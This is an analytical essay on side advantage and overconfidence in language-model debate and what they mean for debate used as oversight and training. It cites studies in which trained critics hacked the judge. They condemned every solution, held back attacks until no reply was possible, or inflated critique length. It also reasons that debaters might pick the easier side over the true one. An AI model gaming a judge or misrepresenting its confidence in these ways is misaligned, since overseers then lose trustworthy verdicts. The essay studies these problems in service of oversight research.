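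Developers can also provide feedback during training. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes teaching debating models to state calibrated confidence through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. The rewards depend partly on whether answers are correct. To teach a model about side advantage, developers could instead tell it its side each time and reward accurate predictions of the verdict. The model might then learn to bet lower as the proposition without being able to explain why.

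Feedback may improve a debater's bets without making it less overconfident. Meer and Van Wesep (2007) compared college debaters' predictions with their results in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* to test a theory by Compte and Postlewaite. According to the theory, confidence improves performance, so some overconfidence can be worth keeping even though it leads to worse decisions. If so, experience should make predictions more accurate without necessarily reducing their average bias.

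A debater could adjust to its side in exactly this way. Suppose its chance of winning on equal terms is 50%, but it believes the chance is 73%, and it knows the opposition's true advantage. It would bet 52 as the proposition and 87 as the opposition. Both bets are too high, but their average expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for betting 73 on both sides and 0.25 for betting 50 on both. Debaters' bets can therefore average above 50 even if they adjust to their side. The difference between their bets as the proposition and as the opposition shows whether they do.

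## Whether debaters adjust to their side

Prasad and Nguyen's ten models adjusted their bets to their side only slightly, if at all. In the 60 debates between different models, opening bets averaged 72.9. To match the verdicts, opposition bets would have had to average 71.7 and proposition bets 28.3, a difference of 43 points. The 72.9 average combines both sides, so it doesn't show the difference between them, but the spread of the bets limits how large that difference could have been.

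The opening bets averaged about 73, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. If every opposition debater had bet 81 and every proposition debater 65, the standard deviation would have been eight, and any variation within a side would have increased it. The two sides' average bets therefore can't have differed by more than about 16 points. Proposition debaters must have put their chance of winning at 65% or more on average, but they won 28% of their debates.

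A small adjustment is still possible, such as the ten-point difference that the record of human tournaments might justify. The bets could also have differed by ten points in the wrong direction, with proposition debaters more confident. If the opposition's true win rate is 59%, the low end of the 95% interval, a full adjustment would require a difference of 18 points, slightly more than the spread of the bets allows. The models could have adjusted fully only if the opposition's advantage was even smaller, which is possible because the debates covered just six motions.

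Opposition debaters may have looked well calibrated by accident. The models' average overconfidence nearly equaled the opposition's advantage, so a debater that bet 72 whichever side it argued would be about right as the opposition and 44 points too high as the proposition. Its opposition debates alone would make it look well calibrated.

Self-debates would give the cleanest comparison, because both opening bets come from the same model on the same motion. If the opposition copy regularly bets more than the proposition copy, the side must be the reason, but an average over both copies would hide the difference.

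### Bets during the debate

A debater that starts out too confident should usually become less confident as the debate goes on. If a proposition debater believes it has a 73% chance of winning but really has a 28% chance, its evidence will look weaker after the opponent's replies than it expected, and its main claims will fail more often. If it reads these signs correctly, its bets should fall on average.

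The average bet in Prasad and Nguyen's debates rose from 72.9 after the first round to 83.3 after the third. The table gives each model's averages over both sides.

| Model | Opening bet | Closing bet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 78.8 | 92.8 | +14.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 | 88.8 | +15.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 | 88.3 | +20.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 79.1 | 86.4 | +7.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 84.5 | +7.0 |
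| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 83.3 | +11.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 82.7 | +15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 81.7 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6 | 80.4 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 64.0 | −1.4 |
| All debaters | 72.9 | 83.3 | +10.3 |

By the end, both sides were too confident. The closing bets had a standard deviation of about 10, so the two sides' average bets can't have been more than about 20 points apart, and each must have been at least 73. That is slightly above the opposition's win rate and about 45 points above the proposition's. Proposition debaters may have lowered their bets a little during the debates, but only if they had started more confident than their opponents.

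Some closing bets would have been too high even for excellent debaters. QwQ 32B would have had to win about eleven of its twelve debates to justify its average bet of 92.8. The jury's unreliability should also have kept the bets down, although the debaters had no information about how often this jury made mistakes. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, even a debater that certainly argued better has only a 90% chance of winning.

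Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose average bet fell. In self-debates, its opening bets averaged 43, below the 50 that two copies of one model should average, while the other nine models all opened above 50. Gemini's bets in self-debates also varied widely. It could have been adjusting to its side, betting very low as the proposition and moderately high as the opposition, or its bets could have varied with the motion or for no good reason. The average doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so neither a low nor a high average is evidence of whether a model recognises a weak side.

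Across all ten models, bets in self-debates rose from 64.1 to 75.2. The opening bets were about nine points lower than in debates between different models. This may mean that debaters partly account for their opponent's strength, since a copy can't be a weaker debater. To account for it fully, they would have had to lower their opening bets by 23 points.

Confidence can also rise outside debate. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologists Trent Cash and Danny Oppenheimer describe experiments in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after a task. People who had overestimated their scores usually lowered their estimates afterwards, although they often remained slightly overconfident. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. In a task that involved identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches, Gemini predicted that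 it would get about ten right. It got fewer than one right on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14.

Cash and Oppenheimer collected their data over two years and found overconfidence in successive versions of several chatbots. On programming tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a problem, and models trained to reason at length predicted their own success no better than other models did. A debater's growing confidence may therefore come from having produced more work and have little to do with having an opponent.

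### Why a model overrates its own case

One possible explanation is that models favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger bias.

A model's preference for its own style could help explain why it is overconfident against a different model, but not why it is overconfident in self-debates, where both sides have the same style and the preference would favor them equally. Something about being one of the two debaters must have raised the bets in self-debates, such as the instruction to win or information about which speeches were the model's own.

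Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that knowing which answer is its own affects a model's confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, a model answered a question, received advice from another model, and then gave a final answer. It was less likely to change its mind when it could see its first answer than when the researchers hid it. A debater can always see its earlier speeches, and each round adds another.

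But Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. If that were true in a debate, every opposing speech should have sharply reduced the bets. The difference may arise because a debater is told to defeat the opposing argument, whereas a model that receives advice is trying to find the right answer. A debater that reads an objection immediately looks for a reply, and if it finds one, it may count the objection as a point in its favour.

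The timing of the bets may have made this worse, because the latest argument each debater knew of was always its own. A careful debater would have allowed for the opposing speech it hadn't yet seen.

None of this explains why the bets varied so little by side. A debater could overrate its case by 20 points on both sides and still bet much less as the proposition. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) is more relevant. It compares the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions of varying difficulty with psychologists' findings about people. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence varies less with difficulty than their success does. The models' confidence varied even less.

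Arguing a weak side is a more difficult task, so the same insensitivity to difficulty would lead proposition and opposition debaters to make similar bets. This is an inference from question-answering experiments on three models older than most of Prasad and Nguyen's. The same experiments also showed that a role can change a model's confidence, because models asked to answer as an expert or a layman gave confidence estimates that fitted the stereotype. "Proposition" and "opposition" might have similar associations, but these results don't show which of the two would sound more confident.

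Prasad and Nguyen used models available in early 2025, and newer ones may have different biases. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, found that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026, was often underconfident. In one case the agent had to estimate the chance that turnout in an election would pass a threshold. It calculated from past elections that about 1.34 million people would vote, which was enough, but called the calculation unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted.

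That example comes from the agent's worst forecasts, which human forecasters had picked out for review, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The agent was also predicting a real event and had no side to defend. The example does count against the idea that language models overestimate every probability they are asked for. A 2026 model might place lower bets in a debate, but lower bets alone wouldn't show that it had adjusted for its side.

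### People who argue for an assigned side

Human debaters seem to distinguish much more than the models do between debates they expect to win and those they expect to lose. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, American college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, about eight points less than the models' opening bets. The standard deviation of their predictions was 35 points, more than four times that of the models.

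The average prediction of 65% suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, since the debaters who answered may have been better than their opponents. If predictions with this average and such a large spread were perfectly calibrated, their Brier score would be about 0.11. A forecaster would get the same score by naming the winner of every debate with 88% confidence and being right 88% of the time. Debaters are unlikely to predict results that well, so many of the very high and very low predictions were probably too extreme.

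These figures are consistent with debaters either adjusting for their side or ignoring it. A debater could give herself a 40% chance of winning as the proposition and 80% as the opposition, or she could consider only her opponent's reputation. College debaters could learn how their side affects their chances, because they argue both sides over a season and hear the verdicts.

Tournaments that assign sides at random provide a better test of how being assigned a side affects debaters' beliefs. With enough debaters, the draw must have caused most of any difference in opinion between the two sides afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues studied random assignment at four international competitions and found that debaters came to believe in the side they had drawn. Their answers to factual questions shifted in its favour, they became more willing to give money to charities whose goals matched it,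 and they rated its chances higher in other debates on the same motion.

Debaters' views changed before the debate, while they were preparing their arguments. An hour of hearing the other side did not make the two groups' views converge again. Schwardmann and colleagues offered some debaters ten times the reward for accurate answers, and the effect persisted, so it is unlikely that debaters were merely saying what suited their role. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments.

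Debaters who believe in their side can still allow for its weakness, because they can overrate their chances on both sides and still expect to do worse on the weaker one. Schwardmann and colleagues' experiment shows only that debaters' estimates move towards their own side. A test of whether they also allow for a weak side would check whether debaters on both sides gave the proposition lower chances on motions where it did worse.

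Vetoes suggest that human debaters can sometimes recognise a hard side. But teams veto a motion before preparing a case on it, so they have had less opportunity to persuade themselves.

People also come to believe in their side when both sides read the same case file. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants read the file, played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a small payment if the guess was close. Plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average than defendants'.

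The judge's decision in this experiment didn't depend on who was playing the plaintiff, so an unbiased participant would have guessed the same amount in either role. The difference between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses therefore measures how far people came to believe in their side. It doesn't measure whether they noticed the strength of the case, because a plaintiff could see that the claim was weak, expect much less than $100,000, and still expect more than the defendant did.

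Much of the bias came from reading the file with a role in mind. When participants knew their role before they read it, plaintiffs and defendants differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the difference was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. People seem to notice and remember the facts that help them, and they can't easily reread the file neutrally.

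Other experiments suggest that people are overconfident partly because overconfidence helps them persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a difficult test and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This half became privately more confident that they had done well, before they had persuaded anyone. The researchers also varied people's confidence with partly random feedback and found that more confident people were more convincing.

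Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects. They also found that when people could choose what information to gather about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways likely to bring good news. A debater who behaves like this might read about the debates her side won and skip the ones it lost, in which case access to the results would do little to correct her expectations.

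The same explanation may not apply to the models' bets, even though the models also had to persuade a judge. Their bets were private in the main experiment, and nothing in these findings shows that confidence in a private bet made their speeches more convincing. Training might have taught the models to write confidently about whatever they defend, and that confidence might carry over to their bets.

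### Ways of making debaters less confident

Prasad and Nguyen told models in one version of the self-debates that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another, each model had to think about why either side might win. The table compares both versions with ordinary self-debates.

| Instruction | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
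| Consider why the opponent might win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.05 |
| Chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

Asking debaters to consider how they might lose prevented most of the rise in confidence, but it didn't lower their opening bets. Their final confidence was about five points lower than that of debaters given no special instruction, but still about 20 points above 50. The instruction seems to have made models respond more to what happened during the debate without correcting their initial confidence.

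Stating the chance as 50% produced the opposite pattern. Opening bets were no longer overconfident on average, but the average then rose to 57. Some of that rise could have been justified, because opposition debaters were right to raise their bets if they noticed that they had the easier side. If their bets rose to 64 while proposition debaters stayed at 50, that would account for the whole increase, and the proposition debaters' mistake would have been failing to lower their bets. If both sides rose by seven points, neither had noticed the side advantage.

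Prasad and Nguyen also ran a version with public bets, which might have shown whether models bet high to impress an opponent. But the main text and the appendix differ on whether these debaters were also told that their chance of winning was 50%, so it isn't clear which version to compare them with.

Babcock and Loewenstein describe a similar remedy that worked much better on people. Before negotiating, some participants had to list the weaknesses of their own case. The difference between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling participants about the bias did not narrow the difference. Asking for specific weaknesses may work because it makes people look for facts they had overlooked, whereas a general warning lets them think that only their opponent is biased.

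In their instruction, Prasad and Nguyen asked about the opponent's chances, which isn't quite the same as asking debaters to list their own weaknesses. A model can respond with a few weak arguments for the other side and then explain why they fail. Requiring the debater to name the part of its own case most likely to lose would be closer to the remedy for litigants. It would also suit the proposition, whose trouble often comes from a single weak link.

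The lawsuit experiments also suggest asking for a bet before the debater starts arguing. The debater could read the motion and estimate the proposition's chances without knowing which side it will get. The researcher would then assign a side and ask again before the first speech, after it, and after each later round. A shift right after assignment would show that having a side affects the model's judgment, while a shift after the first speech would suggest that writing the case does. Prasad and Nguyen took their first bets after the opening speech, when both shifts could already have happened.

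Feedback could help some models. When researchers showed models examples of their own past successes and failures on programming tasks, some became better at deciding which tasks to accept, but others did not. Researchers could tell a debater how often each side had won to learn whether it ignores which side it is on because it lacks this information or because it can't use it.

Schwardmann suggested a different remedy for people in an interview with Carnegie Mellon University. He said that competitive debate doesn't lead people to agree, and that a more collaborative search for the truth might help them avoid persuading themselves. A model instructed to win a debate can't follow that advice while debating, but a copy that reads the same transcript without being assigned a side can make the prediction instead. The copy would still share the model's general weaknesses, such as its insensitivity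 to difficulty, but it wouldn't be influenced by having argued a case. If it gave the proposition a 35% chance of winning where the proposition debater gave itself 75%, that would show that the model could recognize the proposition's weakness, but that arguing for the proposition kept it from doing so.

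## What an unequal format does to debate as oversight and training

People who use debate to oversee an AI system want to learn from the verdict which side is right. Suppose they hold 200 debates, and the proposition is right in 100 of them and the opposition in the other 100. The judge picks the right side 80% of the time when the opposition is right, but only 50% of the time when the proposition is right.

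| | Opposition wins | Proposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition is right | 80 | 20 |
| Proposition is right | 50 | 50 |
| All debates | 130 | 70 |

The opposition is right in 80 of its 130 wins (62%), and the proposition is right in 50 of its 70 (71%). The judge's overall accuracy is 65%, so anyone who had 65% confidence in every verdict would trust opposition wins slightly too much and proposition wins too little.

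Proposition wins are rarer than opposition wins, and they are stronger evidence of which side is right because the judge seldom awards one by mistake. The proposition wins 2.5 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong, compared with 1.6 times for the opposition. The rarer win is always the stronger evidence if each side is right equally often and the judge does better than chance overall.

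An overseer needs to know how often claims of this kind are true, as well as how the format treats each side. If only 30% of the motions are true and the judge is the same, the proposition is right in 52% of its wins and the opposition in 79%.

A side advantage is hard to see in average accuracy. The opposition won 65% of the debates, but removing its advantage by shifting the log-odds of every verdict by the same amount would make the judge only two points more accurate, at 67% on both sides. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026) reports a score that gives equal weight to "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, because some formats make a judge more likely to agree with whoever proposes an answer, and raw accuracy can hide the direction of the mistakes.

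### Rewarding speeches for winning

In self-play training, one model argues both sides, and training makes winning speeches more likely and losing speeches less likely. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and the training program subtracts 0.5, the average over both sides, from each result. If the proposition wins 28.3% of debates, as in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, its speeches score −0.217 on average and the opposition's score +0.217. Training therefore penalises the weaker side's speeches on average, however good they are.

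The usual remedy is to subtract each side's average result from its individual results. A proposition win then scores +0.717 and a loss −0.283, and these scores average zero over all the proposition's debates.

Researchers disagree about what the shared average does wrong. According to *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), it biases the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the model. But *GameSmith* (2026) points out that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the player's action leaves the gradient unbiased. The mathematics supports *GameSmith*. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes speech *y*, these probabilities add up to 1, so

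Σ π(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0.

A penalty that is the same for every possible speech cancels out on average over many samples, because the probabilities of the speeches can't all fall at once. In any one batch, however, the program penalises only the speeches the model happened to write, which makes the others more likely. So the side advantage adds noise to training without changing its long-run direction.

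The shared average adds more noise when the sides are more unequal. The average squared score is 0.25 with the shared average and 0.20 with the proposition's own average, so using the proposition's own average would require roughly a fifth fewer debates for the same precision. If the proposition won only 5% of debates, it would require about four fifths fewer.

Noise of this kind can be harmful. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, keeping a separate running average of rewards for each game and role. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, its reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. The two players' rewards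 always summed to zero, so an average shared between them would have been zero and changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from treating games and roles separately, though the experiment didn't include debates.

A separate average can't help a side that always loses. Every result then equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing about which speeches were better.

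### How researchers have trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael avoided the problem differently in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. At each turn, they had the model write two speeches for the same side of the same question, continued the debate from each, and compared the judge's final confidence in that side. If the side is hard to defend, the judge's confidence is lower after both speeches, so most of the side's disadvantage cancels out in the comparison.

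Some of a side's disadvantage remains in the training reward. On an even side, two speeches might leave the judge 50% and 60% confident. If the side's odds were about seven times worse, the same speeches might leave the judge 12% and 17% confident, and the better one would earn a smaller reward. Using log-odds as the reward would keep the difference between the speeches constant, but a model trained that way won only 42% of its debates against one trained on plain confidence. After training, the judge's accuracy on questions about short stories rose by four percentage points.

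More recent experiments give the debaters different jobs. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues had one copy of a model propose a solution to a mathematics problem while another criticised it. They ran eight debates on each problem and compared each debater's rewards with the average for its role on that problem. This adjusts for both the problem's difficulty and the debater's role. A similar method for motion debates would need a separate average for each side of each motion, because side advantage varies so much between motions.

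The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer format, the critic first said that a solution looked right, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's solutions still became more accurate, probably because its training compared solutions to the same problem, and correct ones did better than incorrect ones even though the judge rejected most of both. Wells and colleagues showed results from a single random seed, so another run might turn out differently.

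Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a similar contest with harder mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words. With this limit, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards. When the proposer trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then collapsed. However, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in so few words.

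It isn't clear that the critic has to learn. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had models write several speeches and kept the best. Improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, and a fixed critic can't learn to exploit the judge. But when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary training runs, the results were no better than training without a critic. Choosing the best of several speeches changes a model's behaviour less than training does, which may explain why the results differ.

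### What the remedies remove

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random sides | One debater's luck in getting the easier side, over many debates | The side advantage in each verdict |
| Side-swapped pairs | The side advantage when comparing two debaters | The same advantage in both verdicts on the motion |
| Judging both reading orders | The judge's preference for a place on the page | Speaking order, the burden of proof and the motion |
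| Simultaneous speeches | The extra reply and the last word | Reading order, labels and the burden of proof |
| Rewriting the motion | An imbalance caused by the wording | Any advantage built into the format |
| Correcting for a known advantage | The average advantage, whatever its cause | Differences between motions and errors in the estimate |

Assigning sides at random and repeating each debate with the sides swapped both help identify the better debater. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) swaps sides this way, as Khan and colleagues did. Arnesen and colleagues also held each debate twice, and gave the win to the model in which the judge had more confidence on average. But neither method makes the judge fairer to the proposition. In the example with 200 debates, swapping the debaters would leave the truth on the same side and the judge just as likely to miss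 it.

Khan and colleagues showed the judge both reading orders, but researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues instead placed the correct answer first or second at random. They concluded that this was enough because, although their judges often favoured one position, using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy.

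Khan and colleagues had more reason to use both orders. When they used only one, they always put the correct answer first, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. A judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. Using both orders prevents this, but so does random placement, with half as many runs.

Random placement works less well when verdicts serve as rewards, because a weak speech may be rewarded for appearing in the favoured position. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method in which a model writes eight answers to a prompt and then judges all 28 pairs in both orders. If reversing the order changes the preferred answer, the method counts the pair as a tie. This removes rewards that depend on position, but the judge may still prefer the same bad answer in both orders.

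Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also compared sequential with simultaneous debates and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. They concluded that the second speaker's possible advantage was unimportant, but that doesn't follow, because accuracy is a poor measure of side advantage. If each speaker is assigned the correct answer equally often, a preference for the second speaker favors the correct answer in half the debates and the wrong one in the other half. Their result is therefore compatible with the advantage that Carro and colleagues found for the second debater.

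Simultaneous speeches might also prevent the late attacks that Wells and colleagues saw. They suggest, but haven't tested, having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. Neither debater could then answer the other's last speech, though, so either side could save a false claim for the end and it would go unchallenged.

Rewriting motions suits tournaments better than oversight. A tournament can replace an unbalanced motion with a fairer one, but someone who needs to know whether a particular program is safe can't ask about a different program. They could debate "This program is safe" and "This program is unsafe" separately, so that each answer carries the burden of proof once. If the proposition lost both debates, they would at least know that neither answer had met the burden.

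Correcting for a known side advantage is easiest when the judge states a probability. If the opposition wins 71.7% of debates between equals, and this advantage lowers the proposition's log-odds equally in every debate, the proposition should get the verdict whenever the judge gives it more than a 28.3% chance. If the judge names only a winner, a correction may change only how much to trust the verdict. In the example with 200 debates, the winner was more likely to be right than wrong whichever side won, so a correction would not reverse any verdicts.

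Such a correction may rest on an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for the opposition's win rate in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment would put the threshold anywhere from 19% to 41%. The correction would also unfairly favour the proposition on a balanced motion. Since debaters learn new tactics during training, an advantage measured at the start may have changed by the end.

If the opposition wins more often because it is right more often, correcting for its higher win rate does harm. Researchers should therefore estimate the format's bias from debates with known answers in which each side is right equally often, or at least from debates where they can adjust for the difference.

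### Roles that are meant to be unequal

Some protocols deliberately give the debaters different jobs. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, one debater sets out a long computation, the other can point to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only a small part of the work. The honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if its opponent can do vastly more. The judge can check so little because the opposition is free to attack a single step, the same freedom that seemed to disadvantage the proposition in ordinary debates.

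The same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can express doubt without having to find the exact flaw in a long argument. The guarantee that honesty wins depends on assumptions, including that tiny errors in the probabilities don't change the answer.

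In such protocols, the prover should be able to win with a true claim, and its opponent should be able to win against a false one. Equal win rates would be the wrong goal. Suppose 90% of a prover's claims are true. A perfect judge would let the prover win 90% of the time, and a judge who split the wins evenly would be wrong in at least 40% of debates.

That argument doesn't excuse every lopsided result. When the judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment rejected correct solutions, the critic won debates it should have lost. To detect this, researchers have to measure the judge's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect claims, or use a measure that accounts for both. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic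 than without one. This is better evidence that the roles worked as intended than an even split of wins would have been.

Theory also doesn't guarantee what training will produce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implement prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives.

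### If debaters notice the advantage

A debater that knows which side usually wins may choose that side even when it is wrong. In the example with 200 debates, a debater that knows a motion is true has a 50% chance of winning on either side, so it has no reason to choose the proposition. If the judge recognised true motions only 45% of the time, the debater would win more often by arguing against them. Training debaters to win therefore encourages an honest choice of side only if the judge is right more than half the time on true motions and more than half the time on false ones, which an average accuracy of 65% doesn't guarantee.

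Letting a model choose its side also affects training. A program can subtract the average result for the side a debater was assigned, which corrects for one side being easier. But if the model chooses its own side, the choice is also rewarded, and subtracting the side's average from that reward would hide whether the choice was good. Without the subtraction, the model would learn to prefer the easier side.

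Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested what they call open debate, which is close to letting a debater choose its answer freely. They reused existing debates and counted a model as having chosen its answer if it was defending the one it would have given on its own. This answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. When it was wrong, judges noticed far more often in a debate than when a single model argued for it unopposed. But these models hadn't picked an answer to suit the judge, as Carro and colleagues' debaters often did.

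Conceding could save a judge from some mistakes, but debaters need an incentive to do it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it earned rewards only when the judge voted against the proposer. In preliminary runs, they also tried allowing draws, but this did no better than training without a critic.

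A debater might concede more often if conceding earned a partial reward, but unequal sides make the amount hard to set. In the earlier example, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. A proposition debater that knows the truth has a 50% chance of winning when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, so a reward of 0.4 would lead it to concede only when it was wrong. An opposition debater has an 80% chance when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, so it would never concede for 0.4. The opposition would need more than 0.5, but for that much the proposition would concede even when it was right.

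Debaters could also tell the judge how confident they are of winning. The judge would have to adjust for which side each debater is on, because a chance of winning is different from a chance of being right. In the example, a proposition debater should say 50% if it is certain that the motion is true and 20% if it is certain that the motion is false. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should say 35%, while an equally uncertain opposition debater should say 65%. A judge who read those last two numbers as chances of being right would wrongly conclude that both debaters thought the motion was probably false.

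Reports like these would help only if debaters knew the side advantage and stated their chances honestly. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment bet privately but were still too overconfident for their bets to help much. Showing the bets to the judge would give debaters another reason to exaggerate. A developer could instead hide the bets from the judge and reward debaters separately for accurate predictions. The overseer could then compare the bets with the verdict afterwards.

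There is some evidence that debaters know things their arguments don't convey. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well, while one rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. Debaters might convey some of that knowledge directly by stating a probability. But the researchers trained both critics on problems with known answers, and debate is most useful for questions without them.
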